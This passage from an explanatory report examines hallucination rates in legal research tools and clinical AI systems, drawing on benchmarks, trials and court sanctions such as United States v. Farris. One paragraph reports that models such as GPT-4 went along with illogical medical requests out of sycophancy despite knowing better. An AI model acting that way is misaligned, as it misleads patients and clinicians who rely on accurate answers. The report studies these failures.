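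Vals AI invited the most widely used research vendors, but neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results. Some vendors that had signed up for legal research in an earlier Vals AI study chose not to take part in this one. Participants could also withdraw before publication, so a vendor with poor results could avoid having them published. The results are therefore better evidence about the four products than about the market. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

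The study offers little evidence that domain training made the legal products more accurate. Alexi's product was trained on case law and Counsel Stack offers specialised models, yet neither was clearly more accurate than ChatGPT. Vals AI attributes the legal products' better citations to their databases, which seems plausible. But the products also differed in their underlying models and instructions, so the study can't isolate the effect of the databases or of training. The study also did not include Harvey's trained models. The LegalHalBench experiments did isolate the effect of legal training, but only in small models and on Chinese law.

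All of the products except ChatGPT did worse on the 14 questions that covered more than one jurisdiction, where scores were 14 points lower on average. The tools are therefore likely to do worse than their overall scores when a lawyer uses them to compare the law in several states.

### Errors in finished work

A tool's raw answers can contain more errors than reach a client, because someone should check them first. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) measured law students' finished work in a randomised trial. The trial tested Vincent AI, a 2024 research product that used retrieval, and o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, 127 students each completed two tasks with each tool and two without AI. The tasks included drafting a contract and analysing a complaint.

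Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students produced about as many hallucinations with Vincent AI as without AI. vLex, which makes Vincent AI, gives the counts from that version in *Ready for Primetime* (2025): three with Vincent AI, four without AI and 11 with o1-preview.

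If all 127 students completed their tasks, each condition produced about 254 pieces of work. The 11 hallucinations affected at most about 4% of the work done with o1-preview, and the three affected about 1% of the work done with Vincent AI. vLex calls this difference significant, but the counts are small. If both tools were equally likely to cause hallucinations and each one occurred independently, a split at least as uneven as 11 to three would still arise about 6% of the time. vLex's announcement also claims that Vincent AI produced fewer hallucinations than humans, but the difference between Vincent AI's three and the humans' four is too small to be meaningful.

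These low rates are not comparable with the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found, because the students had time to correct a tool's mistakes and many of the tasks were drafting exercises. The trial suggests that retrieval can help, since Vincent AI had it and produced fewer hallucinations, but it can't establish this because the tools also differed in their built-in instructions and probably in their base models. The trial also didn't include the same model with and without legal training.

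OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access but did not fund the study. The published version appeared in 2026 but describes tools from 2024. Among these tests, only the Vals AI study used products from 2025, and it collected its answers a month before Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal. General models have improved since then, so error rates may well be lower now, but these studies can't show by how much.

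### Why court cases do not give a rate

The most visible evidence of recent errors comes from the courts. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about filings that contained AI hallucinations. It listed 1,870 cases by 11 August 2026. In October 2025, Vals AI put the number of reported instances worldwide at more than 370. If the two figures cover the same kinds of case, the total grew about fivefold in ten months.

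Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many filings people had drafted with AI. The 1,870 cases would be about 0.9% of 200,000 such filings, but about 0.09% of two million. The trend is just as hard to interpret, because the rate would have halved if cases had increased fivefold while AI-assisted filings increased tenfold.

The count also misses errors that nobody noticed or that a judge did not mention in a decision. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fabricated citations, so some of the increase may come from better detection. But people may file the same fabricated citation in several documents, and a database of cases would count it only once.

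An analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, found that 114 cases involving lawyers came overwhelmingly from solo practitioners and small firms. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible for 64 of them. Small firms may have fewer people to check citations, they may rely more on free chatbots, or larger firms may catch more errors before filing. The cases alone can't show which explanation is right.

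Government lawyers have made the same mistake. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that a former Assistant US Attorney had filed an AI-drafted brief without verifying it. The brief contained fabricated quotations and misstated case holdings. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* describes more than 24 fake citations in one set of appeals, *Whiting v. City of Athens*. A database might count each dispute as one case, although the filings contained very different numbers of errors.

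### United States v. Farris

The best-documented recent case involving a specialised tool is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026). The court had appointed Steven Howe, a lawyer with 40 years' experience, to represent John Farris in an appeal against his sentence for drug trafficking. A member of Howe's staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, to create a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. He repeated the process for a second brief.

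The judges became suspicious partly because the first brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. One was attributed to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, and the other two to earlier decisions of the same court. They searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so a mix-up between sources was unlikely.

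The briefs also misstated both decisions. They claimed that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a longer sentence, but the court had upheld it. They said there was no evidence in *United States v. Anthony* that the defendant had directed anyone, although he had conceded that he had. Howe admitted that the AI had generated the quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly.

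All the sources exist, so a simple citation lookup would not have flagged them. The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe. It also warned, citing the study by Magesh and colleagues, that lawyers need to understand the risks of even those tools that come from trusted legal vendors.

The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. *Farris* shows that a specialised tool launched after the academic tests could still contribute fabrications to a filed brief. It provides no evidence about how often this happens, or whether CoCounsel's model, its retrieval or something else caused the errors.

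### What lawyers have to check

Existing rules make US lawyers responsible for AI's mistakes. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to be competent and to reasonably supervise work by nonlawyers. The judges in *Farris* applied these duties. They said that lawyers must verify the citations and legal claims they submit, whatever tools they use, and that Howe should not have relied on staff to supervise the AI's work.

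The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week and concludes that courts agree on the duty to verify but differ over how harshly to punish lawyers who fail. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit dealt with similar errors. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) described a brief with quotations, citations and assertions that the case law did not support.

Magesh and colleagues point out that a lawyer who verifies each claim by hand may lose much of the time the tool saved. At five minutes per citation, checking 1,000 citations would take about 83 hours. Checking a random fifth would take less than 17 hours but leave about 80% of the false ones unexamined.

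### How many errors survive review

Let N be the number of citations, f the share that are false and d the share of false citations that reviewers catch. The number left after review is

N × f × (1 − d)

If 50 of 1,000 citations are false and reviewers catch 90% of those, five remain. Judges read whole briefs, so the error rate per brief matters too. If each brief contains 20 citations and the remaining errors fall at random, about one brief in ten will still contain a false citation.

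| False citations before review | Left if reviewers catch 50% | Left if they catch 90% | Left if they catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |

A more accurate tool doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors in court. If a tool produces 50 false citations and lawyers catch 45, five reach the court. If a new version produces only ten, but lawyers trust it more and catch only half, five still reach the court.

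None of these studies measured how many false citations practising lawyers catch in their own work, so 90% is only an assumption. Indirect evidence suggests that careful people miss errors or disagree about them. Howe missed three invented quotations and two misstated holdings in six hours of work. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, a fourth evaluator who followed the written criteria agreed with the original verdict on 85% of 48 sampled answers. Those evaluators were looking for hallucinations, while a lawyer on a deadline is also trying to finish a brief. In the Vals AI study, evaluators gave ChatGPT an average of half a point on a question it had not attempted, and Vals AI could not explain why.

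The share that reviewers catch also depends on the type of error. Suppose the 50 false citations consist of ten invented cases, 15 real cases with invented quotations and 25 real cases that the brief misdescribes. A database search can find all ten invented cases, and searching each source for the quoted words can find the invented quotations. Both checks are quick, and the second would have exposed the quotations in *Farris*. For the other 25, someone has to read the relevant part of each case and compare it with the brief. If lawyers catch 80% of these, five false citations remain, and a hurried reader would have little reason to doubt them because the cases are real.

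## How often clinical tools still fabricate

Clinicians use language models to write notes and summaries, answer medical questions, and get advice during a consultation. No single hallucination rate can cover all three uses, because each needs a different check. A note has to match what the patient and clinician said, an answer has to match medical knowledge, and advice also has to suit the particular patient.

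### Notes written from a consultation

An AI scribe is software that writes clinical notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. A hallucination was a sentence in the note that the transcript did not support, and an omission was a relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

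| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Share that were major | 44% | 17% |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that there were more than three times as many major omissions per note as major hallucinations. A clinic that checked only for hallucinations would miss most of the major errors.

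The doctors classed 43% of the hallucinated sentences as fabrications, meaning that they contained information that was not in the transcript. Another 30% contradicted something relevant in the consultation, such as a note stating that a patient has no allergies after she has mentioned one. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that lists next steps for other staff.

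The researchers used the same GPT-4 model throughout and changed only its instructions and the steps of the workflow. The table shows the errors in three of their 18 experiments, each with 25 notes.

| Set-up | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured instructions | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised instructions, with detailed style rules and an "unknown" option | 1 | 10 | 74 |
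| Extracting a list of facts first, then writing the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The drop from four major hallucinations to one could easily be due to chance, though the drop in major omissions is more convincing. In another series of experiments, revised instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to zero.

Extracting the facts first made every kind of error more common, and that one experiment produced 25 of the study's 84 major hallucinations. The overall rate of 1.47% is therefore an average of good and bad set-ups, and a clinic should not expect it from any particular scribe.

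Asgari and colleagues write that their best set-ups made fewer errors than people do, based on an earlier estimate of one error and four omissions per human-written note. But in their own comparison, clinicians who wrote notes from transcripts made slightly more hallucinations than the model and fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus, and the first instructions they tested came from the company's product. They refined those instructions on a small set of consultations, so the error rate could be higher on new ones.

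A scribe in a real clinic must transcribe speech before writing a note. The doctors in this study compared notes only with transcripts, so they could not have caught a transcription error such as "fifty milligrams" for "fifteen".

The 2026 analysis of edited notes from routine use of a commercial product, described earlier, estimated how often clinicians added details the model had never received. It doesn't show how many false statements they deleted, or how many they signed without noticing. To find out, a clinic would have to keep recordings of a random sample of consultations, with patients' consent, and have someone compare each recording with the draft and the signed note.

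Published rates for medical summaries vary too widely to fill this gap. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, gives a range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches the rate per sentence found by Asgari and colleagues, and the rate per summary for the same notes would be much higher. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, of which only two tested their models on data from other institutions or populations and only one analysed the risks to patients.

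Models without medical training can differ greatly in how often they fabricate. In one of the 11 studies reviewed in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, GPT-4 produced three hallucinated scores on a standard memory test and Llama 2 produced 27. Only one other study in the review measured hallucinations or errors. It found no fabrications in 60 answers to carers' questions, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

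### False details in medical questions

A medical question can itself contain false information, whereas a scribe usually works from a real conversation. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to such errors using 300 short patient cases. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. They counted it as a hallucination when a model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining what the non-existent test result meant.

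Across six models, this happened in 66% of responses under standard settings. An instruction designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the rate to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Making the models' word choices less random had no significant effect, so randomness was not the main cause of these errors.

These rates apply only to questions that contain an invented detail. If one question in 100 contained one, a 66% rate would produce hallucinations in fewer than seven of every 1,000 answers. Clinicians rarely invent a disease, but they do mistype drug names and open the wrong patient's results, and a model that treats its input as correct will not flag these mistakes.

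Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) later repeated their test with GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks*. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With one added instruction, its rate fell to 7.67%. GPT-5 was therefore worse by default but apparently much better at following an instruction to be careful. A hospital that upgrades its model without revising and testing its instructions could see more of these errors. An instruction that makes a model question invented tests might also make it question rare but real ones, so studies should measure how often that happens too.

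Training can help with a related weakness. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* reports that models such as GPT-4 consistently complied with illogical requests that led to false medical information, even though they had the knowledge to object. Such a request might be to explain why a branded drug is safer than a generic with the same contents. The researchers attribute this compliance to sycophancy, and targeted fine-tuning improved the models' responses.

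### Finding false medical answers

A developer could also add a second model to check answers before a clinician reads them. *MedHallu* tests how well models do this. It pairs the true answer to each of 10,000 questions about medical research with a false one written by Qwen2.5 14B. Three other models then tried to pick the true answer from each pair. *MedHallu* generally keeps a false answer only if it fooled at least one of the three, and labels it "hard" if it fooled them all.

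The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of hallucinated answers that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The second column shows scores when the model also received the research text that the question came from.

| Model | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.877 |
| Other general models, average | 0.533 | 0.784 |
| Medically fine-tuned models, average | 0.522 | 0.660 |
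| Llama 3.1 8B, general version | 0.522 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraMedical version | 0.619 | 0.773 |

If half the answers were hallucinated, a program that flagged every answer would score 0.67. Most models scored below that without the text, and the average medical model scored no higher than 0.67 even with the text.

The averages overstate the disadvantage of medical training because they include OpenBioLLM, a medical model whose score fell from 0.484 to 0.424 when it received the text. The two versions of Llama 3.1 8B are a fairer comparison. The medical version did better without the text and slightly worse with it. Medical training seems to have supplied some knowledge, but giving the model the right document helped far more. The models in this test received the right text, so a real tool would gain less whenever its retriever found the wrong document.

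*MedHallu* also includes little fabrication. Invented methods and evidence make up 0.5% of its false answers, or about 50 examples. Misinterpretations of the question account for 76%. In the paper's example, a true statement about vitamin C fails to answer a question about sepsis. Incomplete answers were the hardest to detect. Qwen2.5 7B caught 54% of them, compared with 77% of the fabricated methods and evidence.

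Allowing a "not sure" response raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 0.737 to 0.795, but the model then gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers. A clinic using it as a filter would have to check the rest another way. The medical models seldom chose "not sure". OpenBioLLM gave a definite verdict 99.7% of the time, although its verdicts were among the least accurate.

### Scoring answers with physicians' criteria

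HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, grades models on realistic conversations about health. For each conversation, physicians wrote a list of things a good answer should include and faults it should avoid. Each item adds or subtracts points according to its importance. Another model checks the answer against the list, and the score is

points earned / total of the positive points available

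A HealthBench score combines accuracy, completeness and safety, so it can't be converted into a hallucination rate. Suppose a user describes sudden chest pain. The physicians' scoring list gives 8 points for advice to call an ambulance and 8 for asking about other symptoms, and takes away 8 for recommending a drug that does not exist. An answer that does all three earns 8 of 16 points, or 50%. An answer that only advises calling an ambulance also scores 50%, but it contains no fabrication. A false statement that no item on the list covers may not lower the score.

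Developers can use the same lists in training by treating the score as a reward, much as Harvey did with its checklists for legal assignments. Physicians give this form of human feedback once, in writing, and software applies it to any number of answers. A physician can specify, for example, that an answer must not add findings or must ask for a missing test result. To measure the effect of such training, the developer needs new conversations and preferably human graders.

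In an account of its work in Kenya, OpenAI says its models' HealthBench performance doubled from GPT-4o to o3. The company said in August 2025 that GPT-5 performed considerably better than its earlier models, according to *OpenAI releases new model with health focus* in Becker's Hospital Review. Alshahrani and Behzad list April 2026 scores on HealthBench Hard, a more difficult version of the benchmark: 42.8% for Meta's Muse Spark, 40.1% for GPT-5.4 and 20.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

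These last figures are second-hand and precede the newest models. The same chart includes the 87.6% hallucination-free rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned earlier, which Alshahrani and Behzad say they could not confirm in the original study. The gains on HealthBench come from changing the whole model, so we can't tell from them whether medical text, physicians' feedback or better general training was responsible. The German experiments described earlier did isolate continued pretraining, which seldom raised HealthBench scores.

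### Advice during a consultation

The largest tests of AI advice in real clinics took place at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda built AI Consult into its electronic records. As a clinician types, GPT-4o checks the notes in the background and offers recommendations at key points in the visit. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her diagnose a child who might need surgery, and that she would otherwise have missed the diagnosis.

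Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, randomly assigned clinicians at 15 clinics to work with or without an AI decision-support tool and studied 39,849 patient visits. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) summarises the results. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories, 10% fewer in choosing investigations, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The researchers detected no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but patients did not report significantly better outcomes. OpenAI funded the study, according to UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, and several of its employees were co-authors.

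A second trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026), used patients' health as its main outcome. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who are trained clinicians but not doctors, to use the records system with the tool switched on or off. Experts then decided which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days.

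Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, according to ReachMD, a medical news site. The difference was not statistically significant, although the tool improved clinicians' notes and decisions. If patients were divided evenly between the groups, the margin of error on the difference is at least 0.6 percentage points, so the result is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm. Detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians.

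Better notes can also make care look better than it is when judged from the records. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two Nigerian clinics designed to address this. Physicians examined and treated the same patients as the health workers, then assessed the workers' plans without knowing which ones the workers had written with a model's help. The study also used laboratory tests, which didn't depend on the notes.

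Both Kenyan trials compared clinicians with and without the tool, which makes them good evidence about its overall value. But neither trial compared versions of the model, so they can't show what its training, instructions or choice of base model contributed.

### Why fewer clinical errors does not mean fewer hallucinations

Suppose clinicians working alone misdiagnose 200 of every 1,000 patients. A tool helps them correct 40 of these diagnoses, but its hallucinations lead them to misdiagnose eight others, so the total falls to 168, or 16% fewer. A tool that never hallucinated and helped them correct 32 diagnoses would lead to the same number of misdiagnoses.

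Advice can also be harmful without containing a false statement. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of a decision-support system at 16 Kenyan clinics. The system's guidance agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, but harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters. The most common faults were unsuitable medicines and failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis. Neither is necessarily a hallucination, since a model can recommend a real drug that is wrong for the patient or omit a diagnosis without saying anything false.

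Clinicians fully or partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of those cases. At these rates, 1,000 encounters would include 78 with harmful advice and about 46 in which the clinician at least partly followed it. A clinician's presence is therefore only a partial safeguard, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

The evaluation of medication reviews in NHS primary care tested open models on real patients' records and found 178 failures in 148 patients. Failures to reason about a patient's context outnumbered factual errors by six to one. More medical text would probably not fix most of these failures, as with the faulty reasoning in the doctors' audit described earlier.

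Hallucination and accuracy are related, but too loosely for one to serve as a measure of the other. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* tested seven models on difficult gastrointestinal cases, and 685 of the 1,876 responses contained a hallucination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 21.3%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro the highest, at 62.7%. Models that hallucinated more tended to diagnose less accurately, but the correlation was only −0.46, so hallucination counts accounted for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy.

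Changing the workflow can reduce hallucinations in advice, although an extra step made GPT-4's notes worse. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compared single models with a system that divided the work of recommending emergency stroke treatment among several cooperating models. The system reduced the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6%. Omissions also fell, from 38.5% to 24.5%, so the system did not reduce hallucinations by leaving more out.

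A filter that catches four in five fabrications is not enough when a system makes two or more in each consultation. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested OpenManus, software that lets a model plan and carry out tasks, in 214 simulated consultations. OpenManus invented 728 patient statements and measurements. A second model blocked 532 of these, but the remaining 196 affected the diagnosis in 149 consultations (70%). A version adapted for medical work invented fewer details, and the filter caught about 80% of them, but the rest still affected the diagnosis in 36% of consultations.

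### The comparison that is missing

The evidence still lacks a comparison of different versions of one clinical tool: the original model, the model after training on medical text or expert answers, and the model after training on clinicians' feedback. Every version would need the same instructions, retrieved documents and patients. The experiments with cleaned patient summaries and radiology preferences came closest, but they tested models on past records, not in routine use, where clinicians edit and sign what a model writes.

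Such a comparison would be affordable for notes. At the average rate of major hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found, about 250 notes per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop by half, if the errors were independent. They paid doctors £5 per note, so two reviewers per note would cost about £2,500 for each version, plus a senior clinician's time. Their best instructions reduced the rate to one major hallucination in 25 notes. If the original model started at that rate, the comparison would need nearly 1,200 notes per version.

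For advice, the reviewers would have to judge how clinicians used it as well as the text itself. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had a panel of trained physicians review 1,469 records for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a separate evaluation of the Kenyan tool's use in 2024. A similar panel could record whether each recommendation contained a false statement, whether the clinician followed it, and whether the final decision was right. Researchers could then tell whether the model's medical training had made it more truthful or clinicians had become better at ignoring its mistakes.
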